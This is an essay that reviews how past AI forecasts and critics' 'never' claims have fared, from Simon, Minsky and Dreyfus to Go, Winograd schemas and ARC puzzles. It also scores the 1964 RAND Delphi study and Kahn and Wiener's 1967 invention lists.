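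The third prediction was music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon said in the same speech that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting, so he was forecasting only a little more than he thought he already had. No event is generally agreed to have met this test. One candidate is a 1997 concert at the University of Oregon, where much of the audience mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach. That would mean the prediction took about four times as long as forecast, but the listeners were not critics, and the program had recombined patterns from Bach's own works.

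The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020) "about the characteristics of computer programs" (Gigerenzer and Goldstein). Simon thought that a program simulating human thought was a theory in the same sense as a system of differential equations in physics.

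By the 1970s many psychologists described memory and attention as stages of information processing, which, on a generous reading, could fulfil the prediction for part of psychology. But 69 years after the prediction, most theories of personality, emotion or social behaviour are still verbal claims that researchers test with statistics.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer in New York that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. When a Russian word had two English equivalents, it chose between them by checking a neighbouring word. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that in five years, perhaps three, computers might well be translating several languages in important fields.

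The organisers had chosen the sentences, which hid the difficulty of ambiguous words. If each word in an ordinary 20-word sentence has two possible meanings, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and a neighbouring word often does not show which meaning the writer intended.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up, reported that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also found that human translators were cheaper and that there were enough of them. The US Air Force still started using a Russian–English system called Systran in 1970, so a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes overstates the change when it says the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects after the report. Systran's output was rough, but scientists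 could use it to decide which papers to have properly translated.

If rough translation in regular use is enough, the goal took 16 years, about three times the five years forecast. Fluent translation of everyday text came much later. Google switched its free service to neural networks, which learn from large collections of human translations, in November 2016, almost 63 years after the demonstration, or about 13 times the forecast period. Publishers, courts and hospitals still pay people to translate or check text where a mistake would be serious, so machines have not yet replaced expert translators.

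### Any work a man can do

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the prediction to 1965, so *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it as a forecast for 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and services that depend on meeting customers face to face. However, people would have a comparative advantage in some work even if machines could do everything. If a machine types ten times as fast as a person and cleans twice as fast, an owner with too few machines will still give the typing to the machine and the cleaning to the person. The passage therefore limits how many jobs Simon expected machines to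 take, but doesn't weaken his claim about what they would be able to do. In late 2026, 66 years later, that claim is still unfulfilled, because no machine can do all the work a person can do, which includes plumbing and nursing.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997. A computer beat the world chess champion that year, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation. Machines can now do work in many more areas, including translation and advanced mathematics. Whether few areas remain outside their reach is disputed, and the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 still placed artificial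 general intelligence in the future.

A more extreme quotation attributed to Minsky should not count against him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's 1961 statement that machines "may surpass us" in general intelligence within his lifetime cannot be marked wrong either, because he described it only as a possibility.

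In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest scientific problems would exist by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. If he meant roughly the same machine, his date moved back 16 years in eight years, faster than the date for an American fusion reactor moved back between 1976 and 1990.

### 1973, when late became never

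In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council, which funded British academic science, that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He argued that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of combinations exploded, as it does in chess. In a televised debate that year, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The American military research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding at about this time.

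Lighthill was right that the methods of the time would not scale up, but that was not evidence that other methods would fail. ALPAC had been more careful, since "no immediate prospect" did not rule out success in later decades. Researchers lost grants after both reports.

Many researchers still expected human-level AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The last group has been right so far, though it is unclear how many of them meant "never", because the survey had no separate answer for that.

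The cuts did not stop AI research everywhere. One historian calls the decade from 1975 a boom, driven by the promise of useful applications. Britain, which had cut funding about ten years earlier, restored it in the early 1980s after Japan announced a programme to build intelligent computers.

### Two studies of the record

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many of the famous predictions to their original texts. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people now exaggerate some of it. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He thought the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders.

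He also asked whether he would have believed Simon and Minsky at the time. He thought he might have after fewer than 15 hours of study, but probably not after more than 40, because critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published good objections. He was guessing, and he already knew how the predictions had turned out. He also says his search was unsystematic. Most early researchers published no dates, so the surviving forecasts may come from the most optimistic researchers.

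Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. When a forecaster gave a range, they used the midpoint. The dates often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions they labelled as expert (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as Simon's twenty-year forecast had done. They found little support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

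Their most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, rested on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, and not whether that person was an expert. The two researchers agreed with her. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
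|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although the numbers in each are small.

They also argued that recent predictions were probably as flawed as old ones, because the 15 that had already failed had a similar spread of time horizons to the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect in this argument. Suppose that in 1990, and again in 2010, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 40 years. If AI has not arrived by 2026, the failures are twenty 10-year predictions and ten 20-year ones, while none of the 40-year predictions is due. Failed predictions therefore have shorter time horizons than the whole set even if people predict the same way in both years. If the two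 sets have similar time horizons, the later forecasters must have been predicting differently.

The early forecasts do stand out for their optimism. After AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries from the collection, 65 predictions remained. All six from before 1980 put AI closer than the median distance of 30 years. The chance of that would be 1 in 64 if each were equally likely to fall on either side. The researchers who answered the 1972 survey were less optimistic, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that later surveys also tend to give dates about a decade further off than public statements by similar people. People with exciting forecasts are probably more likely to publish them.

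Neither study can be used to estimate the probability assigned to AI never arriving. Armstrong and Sotala put claims that AI is impossible in a separate category and analysed only predictions with dates.

### Which goals arrived

| Forecast | Years allowed | Event that met it | Years taken | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 10 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 39.5 | 4 |
| New theorem, lenient test | 10 | Robbins problem, 1996 | 39 | 4 |
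| New theorem, strict test | 10 | Navier–Stokes, 2026 | 69 | 7 |
| Music that critics value | 10 | Disputed; perhaps the Bach imitation of 1997 | 40 | 4 |
| Psychology as programs | 10 | Still waiting | 69 so far | at least 7 |
| Translation, rough | 5 | Systran, 1970 | 16 | 3 |
| Translation, fluent everyday text | 5 | Google's neural system, 2016 | 63 | 13 |
| Any work a man can do | 20 | Still waiting | 66 so far | at least 3 |
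| Few compartments of intellect left | 30 | Disputed | 59 so far | at least 2 |

The promised advances in chess, theorem proving and translation arrived late, typically after three or four times the promised wait on a lenient test and much longer on a strict one. These results don't show that four is the usual multiple for AI forecasts, because they leave out goals not yet reached, which may have the largest multiples. The two broadest forecasts have the smallest multiples in the table only because Simon and Minsky allowed more time for them.

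## What critics said machines would never do

Early AI researchers promised too much, and some of their critics ruled out too much by saying that machines would never reach certain goals. Many critics made weaker claims, for example that machines would not reach a goal soon or by a particular method. People who quote them decades later often turn these claims into "never".

### Turing's list and Lovelace's remark

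In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X" and gave sixteen examples of X, some much easier to test than others.

| How to test it | Items on Turing's list | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe what the machine does | Make mistakes; learn from experience; use words properly; make someone fall in love with it; do something really new; behave as diversely as a man | Machines have done all of these except match human diversity |
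| Ask a judge, who may disagree with other judges | Be resourceful; be beautiful; have initiative; have a sense of humour; tell right from wrong | No agreed test |
| No known way to test the inner experience | Be kind; be friendly; fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream; be the subject of its own thought | Machines imitate some of the behaviour |

Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims. He thought they were generalising to all machines from the ones they had seen, which were ugly, varied little in their behaviour and served one narrow purpose each. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He blamed many of the machines' limits on small memories. Machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote.

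The claim that machines cannot make mistakes was always wrong. Turing pointed out that a machine in perfect working order could print "0 = 1", and that a machine that generalised from observations would sometimes generalise wrongly. By 1962, machines could also learn from experience. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, beat a former Connecticut champion that year.

In 1949 the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Alan Turing objected that, on the most extreme version of this view, nobody could be sure that other people think either. He also imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet. Chatbots can now do this, but that does not settle whether they feel anything.

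In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing noted that she was describing one machine on the evidence she had. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital machine, including any that could originate something.

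Whether machines have since proved Ada Lovelace wrong depends on what "know how to order" means. People wrote the software behind the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but they could not have told it the steps, because nobody knew them. The proof contradicts her remark if she meant that machines can produce only results people could have spelled out, but no result could contradict it if she meant to include everything a human-made program produces.

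### Dreyfus on chess and language

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged each one.

| Area | Examples | Prospects for a digital computer |
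|---|---|---|
| Association | Memorising nonsense syllables; translating word by word | Good |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses; checkers; elementary logic | Good |
| Complex formal problems | Chess; Go; harder mathematical proofs | Amenable "to only a small extent" |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Understanding language; guessing riddles; recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |

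Critics of Hubert Dreyfus often quote his sentence "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". It described the programs of 1965 and was not a prediction. It was roughly true when he wrote it, but not for long. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus".

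Dreyfus also had an argument for a lasting limit:

1. A chess program has to judge positions, and so has to define terms such as "danger".
2. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible.
3. Those factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.
4. If the programmer defines each term in isolation, the program plays crudely. If the programmer takes all the connections into account, the program goes round in a loop and cannot play at all.
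5. Human players avoid this because they can leave a term vague until they need to make it precise.

Deep Blue won in 1997 with fairly crude judgements of single positions. Its programmers made up for them with speed. A program that searches several moves ahead does not need a definition of danger that covers a capture two moves away, because it plays out the capture and evaluates the result. Dreyfus was right that his loop would trap some designs, but he did not allow for how much calculation could compensate for crude judgement.

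Hubert Dreyfus was most wrong about everyday activity. He wrote that progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. Ordinary digital computers learned to classify photographs in 2012 and to translate everyday text fluently by 2016.

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's predictions for 1967. He wrote that programs were "still a long way from" an important new theorem, which took at least another 31 years. He also foresaw that a chess player using a machine to calculate variations would be formidable, as many human players with computers later were.

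### The broader thesis

Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that a digital computer following explicit rules could not be intelligent, but he wrote that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one, with sense organs and a body, would no doubt be. In 1965 he had compared AI researchers to alchemists, adding that physicists did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had abandoned the alchemists' methods.

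Dreyfus's broader thesis was that human skill does not consist of following rules. People see at once what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long practice, while a programmer would have to list every relevant fact and then write rules for deciding which facts are relevant. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over", and his thesis has held up well as a criticism of hand-written rules. Translation and image recognition improved greatly after researchers stopped writing the rules and let neural networks find patterns in large collections of examples.

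But a neural network also runs on a digital computer, as a long series of exact arithmetical steps. Dreyfus had conceded in 1972 that such a machine could, in principle, reproduce any process that somebody could represent as instructions for handling discrete elements. He did not expect a program to acquire a skill whose rules nobody could state. His thesis was largely right about hand-written rules, but he said it was about digital computers, and the evidence from translation and pattern recognition is against that claim.

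His defenders today disagree about how to update it. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) takes up his view of thinking as acquired habit and looks for parallels between habits and computational models, which makes neural networks seem to support his view more than contradict it. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that his objection to rules does not apply to deep learning, but argues that deep learning fails in another way, because it reduces context to distances between lists of numbers and does not care about anything. No test result could settle this, since any success would count as more calculation.

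*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that language models invent facts because their basic structure imitates relations between words without any grounding in a world. If so, better training should not remove the problem, which researchers can test.

### Go and common sense

After Deep Blue won, many people expected Go to resist computers for much longer, because a Go player has far more possible moves each turn than a chess player. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the New York Times in 1997 that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In the same newspaper, David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

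Bob Myers, who ran a website on computer Go, told the Taipei Times (2006) that chess-like search would need far more computing power for Go than for chess. He said that if power doubled every 18 months, a machine might play Go this way "sometime in the 22nd century". The newspaper printed his ratio as 1,027, but he must have meant 10²⁷, since a factor of 1,027 is only ten doublings, or 15 years. A factor of 10²⁷ is about 90 doublings, or 135 years, which gives a date of about 2141.

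Myers based this estimate on evaluations 100 times slower and four times as many choices at each turn. Those figures give 10²⁷ only if the program looks about 42 turns ahead, since 100 × 4⁴² is about 2 × 10²⁷. Deep Blue normally looked about 12 turns ahead, which by the same method gives 31 doublings and a date of about 2052.

The Taipei Times article also described a better approach, in which researchers at Microsoft were building a database of professional games so that a program could learn from human moves. Google's AlphaGo learned from millions of human moves and then from games against itself, and combined what it learned with a search that sampled possible continuations. In March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction", Hut wrote in a New York Times article that Deccan Herald reprinted.

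Everyday language seemed more likely to remain beyond machines. In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly half of them right on average. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

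*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than chance in a 2016 contest. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a system first beat chance in 2018, scoring 57.1%. Scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, after researchers took language models trained on large amounts of text and trained them further on similar problems.

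Levesque had argued that the test would be hard to game, but Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped him develop it, concluded that a program can pass without common sense. They found it difficult to guarantee that word associations alone could not give away an answer, partly because the associations depend on which collection of text is used. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the group in February 2011 that people would find clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher had said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

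### Abstract puzzles and original mathematics

François Chollet, a software engineer, designed a set of visual puzzles in 2019 that people could solve from a few examples but computers could not. In 2024 he argued, correctly, that simply making language models larger would not solve them. Within months, that December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles using a different method, in which the company trained the model to reason at length before answering.

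ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs these tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize, the best model scored 0.5% shortly after launch.

Six months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

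The test conditions affect the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the software behind the 99.9% score. Even the lower score is far above what any model achieved in March.

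Original mathematics is also no longer a safe example of what machines cannot do. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem. It states that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, some set of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. The proofs announced later in 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, were more famous.

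| Claim | Year | Wording | What it ruled out | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace on originality | 1843 | "no pretensions to originate anything" | Originality in one machine | Depends on what "originate" means |
| Jefferson on emotion | 1949 | "No mechanism could feel" | Ever | No agreed test |
| Dreyfus on language and patterns | 1965 | "totally intractable" | By digital computer | Wrong: 2012 for photographs, 2016 for translation |
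| Dreyfus on theorems | 1965 | "still a long way from" an important one | Soon | Right |
| Hut on Go | 1997 | "It may be a hundred years" | Soon | Wrong: 19 years |
| Fotland on Go | 1997 | "completely and utterly worthless" | By brute-force search | Right so far |
| Myers on Go | 2006 | "sometime in the 22nd century" | Soon, by chess-like search | Not yet due; another method took 10 years |
| Levesque on Winograd schemas | 2011 | Hard to game (paraphrase) | Passing without understanding | Wrong: 2019 |
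| Chollet on his puzzles | 2024 | Size alone will not solve them (paraphrase) | By larger models alone | Right so far |
| Dean and Naibo on theorems | 2024 | Only statements that a search can confirm (paraphrase) | By AI methods | Wrong: 2026 |

Fotland and Chollet were right about narrow methods, while Dreyfus was wrong about a class of machines that can run any program. A claim about one method is weak evidence about whether a goal is reachable. The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the supposed intractability of learning come closest to proving that machines can never reach a goal, but they have the flaws discussed earlier.

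### The AI effect and the opposite complaint

AI researchers often complain about the "AI effect", in which people stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. Critics make the opposite complaint, that machines pass tests without having the ability the tests were meant to measure. Both complaints can be right about the same event, as in the case of Go.

The New York Times reporter who interviewed Hut is a documented example of the AI effect, because he accepted a test for artificial intelligence and changed his mind after a machine passed it. In 1997 he wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion "will be a sign that artificial intelligence is truly beginning" to match the real thing. After AlphaGo won, he quoted that sentence in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted and added, "That doesn't seem so true anymore."

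In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the opposite complaint. She said that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need only a few. Anyone could have tested the first claim by changing the rules, and AlphaGo would have needed retraining. In 2017 its developers showed that one learning method could master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but they had to train a separate network for each.

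Games played in 2023 gave stronger evidence that a program can master Go without understanding it as humans do. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program better than any human professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board, a trick that most human players would have seen. Researchers had discovered the weakness by training another program to look for weaknesses in KataGo.

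The reporter did change his standard for general intelligence, but he had a good reason, because he had been wrong in 1997 to think that winning at Go would show it. His other prediction, that a machine would have to recognise subtle patterns to win, came true.

### Claims still standing in late 2026

ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score on its puzzles as proof of AGI. According to Live Science, ARC Prize notes that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. This limit and several others remain, but most critics have not stated them in a form that can be scored.

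Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy. He does not say machines will never reach that level, and he is working on a different approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the history of the Winograd schemas, disputed the claim in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

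| Claim | Wording that could be scored |
|---|---|
| LeCun: language models are not a viable path | No system built mainly around a model trained to predict text will meet a named definition of AGI by 2040 |
| Mitchell: machines need far more examples than people | No program will reach club standard at a newly invented board game in as few games as a person needs |
| Followers of Dreyfus: language models must invent facts | No model trained only on text will make fewer false statements than a careful expert on a fixed set of questions by 2035 |
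| ARC Prize: closed puzzles miss real-world complexity | No system will match the median new employee at a set of unfamiliar jobs, with the jobs chosen in advance |

The LeCun wording has a weakness, because companies now combine language models with search, tools and other kinds of training. Somebody would have to decide beforehand how much could be added to a language model before it no longer counted as one.

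Marcus has come closer than most critics to making a claim that others can score. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. Another is writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and someone will have to judge whether a book meets that standard.

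## The forecast lists of 1964 and 1967, scored

Most of the predictions in the last two sections are still quoted because somebody found them memorable. Two long lists of predicted inventions from the 1960s give fairer evidence, because readers can score the dull items along with the embarrassing ones. The first came in 1964 from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded, published the second in 1967.

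### How the RAND study worked

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The experts do not meet, so persuasive or famous members have less influence on the others.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of them and used another seven as consultants. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people replied each time. The science panel worked like this:

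1. In the first round, panellists named inventions that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. In the second round, each panellist divided 100% of probability among a series of periods for every item. The last box covered everything after 2013, including never. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance, and took the median of those years.
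3. In the third round, they announced that the panel roughly agreed on 10 items and sent 17 others back. Anyone whose date was much earlier or later than the rest had to explain why.
4. In the fourth round, they circulated the minority's reasons and asked for final dates.

Among the items that panellists were asked about more than once, the range containing the middle half of the answers shrank, at the median, to five eighths of its original width. The panellists came to agree more closely, but they could all still have been wrong.

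The last box in the second round combined "later" with "never", so its numbers do not show how many panellists thought an invention impossible.

### What the panels expected

The final median dates include some good forecasts and some very bad ones.

| Event | Median date | Middle half of answers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Still waiting |
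| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Arguably arrived in the 2020s |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Still waiting |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Still waiting |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Arrived in 2000 |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the world | 2000 | 1985–never | Still waiting |
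| Control of gravity | 2063 | 2030–never | Not yet due |

The genetic forecast was very accurate. In April 2000, doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to babies with an inherited disease by inserting a healthy gene into their cells. The panel had asked only whether this would be feasible, though, and treatments did not go on sale until the 2010s.

The score for machine translation depends on how the forecast was worded. The science panel's list, which is ordered by date, puts "automated language translators" between items dated 1971 and 1975. The Air Force was already using its rough Russian–English system in 1970. The automation panel's forecast also required correct grammar, and its date fell between 1974 and 1979. Machines did not translate everyday text fluently until about 2016, roughly 40 years later.

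Gordon and Helmer also found two patterns in the answers. When the median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two thirds of x to five thirds of x years away. For events expected by 2000, the date by which panellists were 90% sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it even odds. The median date for fusion was 22 years away in 1964, so the first rule puts the middle half of the answers at about 1979 to 2001, close to the actual range. If the second rule also held for fusion, the typical panellist was 90% sure of having it by about 2004.

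The ranges in the table measure how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each one was. If all the panellists had given fusion a 50% chance by 1986, the range would have had no width, even though each of them would have been unsure.

The space panel was most confident about the near future, and Gordon and Helmer attributed its narrow ranges to the firm timetable its members expected to keep. Their summaries of the panels' answers included a permanent Moon base for 1984 and people on Mars for 2000. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, but Congress and the White House then cut the space budget. The timetable was based on what engineers could do if funding continued.

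### How the chance of "never" disappeared from one question

The automation panel first considered "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", the study's closest question to AGI. At least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer then replaced the question with one about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the upper quartile moved from "never" to 2025.

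In the last round, the researchers explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median forecast fell to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. The clearer wording may not explain the whole change, because the panel had also seen its own earlier answers by then, but much of the original doubt was probably about a more ambitious goal. The final median of 1990 doesn't show that a quarter of the panel had answered "never" to the first question.

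Language models can now answer the kind of questions the final wording describes. A score above 150 is harder to interpret, because a program's training may have included similar questions and few people score that high for comparison. On a generous reading, the machine arrived more than 30 years late.

### The events that were supposed never to happen

For at least nine events, the median answer was "never". The best known are the use of telepathy in communications, a coma long enough to serve as a form of time travel, and centralised wiretapping. The space panel gave the same answer for a military force on the Moon and a strategic fleet in orbit around the Sun. Its list is in order of date, so four other events at the end must have had the same median: clearing the radiation belts around the Earth, driving spacecraft with nuclear explosions, powering them by laser from the Moon, and immunising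 people against radiation.

Centralised wiretapping arrived. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States. Journalists reported the next year that it was also recording the content of almost every mobile call in the Bahamas. Telephone lines were already easy to tap in 1964, so the panel was probably judging what governments would allow more than what engineers could build.

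The other eight have not happened. Nobody has found evidence of telepathy that other laboratories can reproduce. Doctors cool some patients for about a day to protect the brain, but nobody can put a person to sleep for decades. Treaties now prohibit military bases on the Moon and nuclear explosions in space, so those two forecasts remain unfulfilled for legal reasons, though a government could abandon the treaties.

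Even a median of "never" could change or differ between panels. In the third round, most of the science panel thought gravity control would probably never occur, yet the panel's final median was 2063. Two panels considered the long coma. The science panel's median was "never", while the space panel expected it by 2100.

Bauman's 2020 article for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the study with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraception, automated translation and robots that replaced some workers. Bauman notes that the panel expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100; it did so in 2022. She also mentions a panellist who predicted control of gravity and the ability to lift enemy troops off the ground. This is slightly unfair to the panel, because Gordon and Helmer added the troops themselves when they considered military uses for the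 panels' forecasts. Bauman chose her examples to interest readers, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

### Kahn and Wiener's three lists

Kahn and Wiener published their lists in *The Year 2000* (1967), which summarised about five years of work at the Hudson Institute. They sorted possible inventions into three groups by how likely they seemed:

- 100 innovations that were "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century"
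- 25 less likely but important possibilities, including "true" artificial intelligence, practical fusion and superconductors that work at room temperature
- ten radical possibilities that might never occur, including antigravity and travel between the stars

People have scored only the first list. All its items have the same deadline, the end of the century. They range from the definite, such as television broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, to the vague, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

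Shortly before the deadline, the economist John Kay (1998) noted in *The future is not what it used to be* that the Hudson Institute had foreseen pocket telephones, fax machines and instant banking, but that very few of its other forecasts had come true. People were not travelling on personal flying platforms, living under the sea or lighting their cities with artificial moons. He concluded that electronics had misled people into thinking that technology as a whole was advancing faster than before.

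### How many of the hundred came true

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar pattern by a more systematic method. Richard Albright asked eight experts, with a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds, to rate every item independently:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
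| 3 | Not yet | Might still happen |
| 4 | Oops | Wrong |
| 5 | What? | Hard to see why anyone predicted it |

He counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The rate was about 80% for computers and communication, and no higher than 50% for any of the other eight fields.

Averaging these labels can mislead. An item that four judges score 1 and four score 3 averages 2 and passes, although half the judges think it has not happened. An item that seven judges score 2 and one scores 3 averages 2.125 and fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that averaging such scores is technically improper but doubts that it changed the overall picture much.

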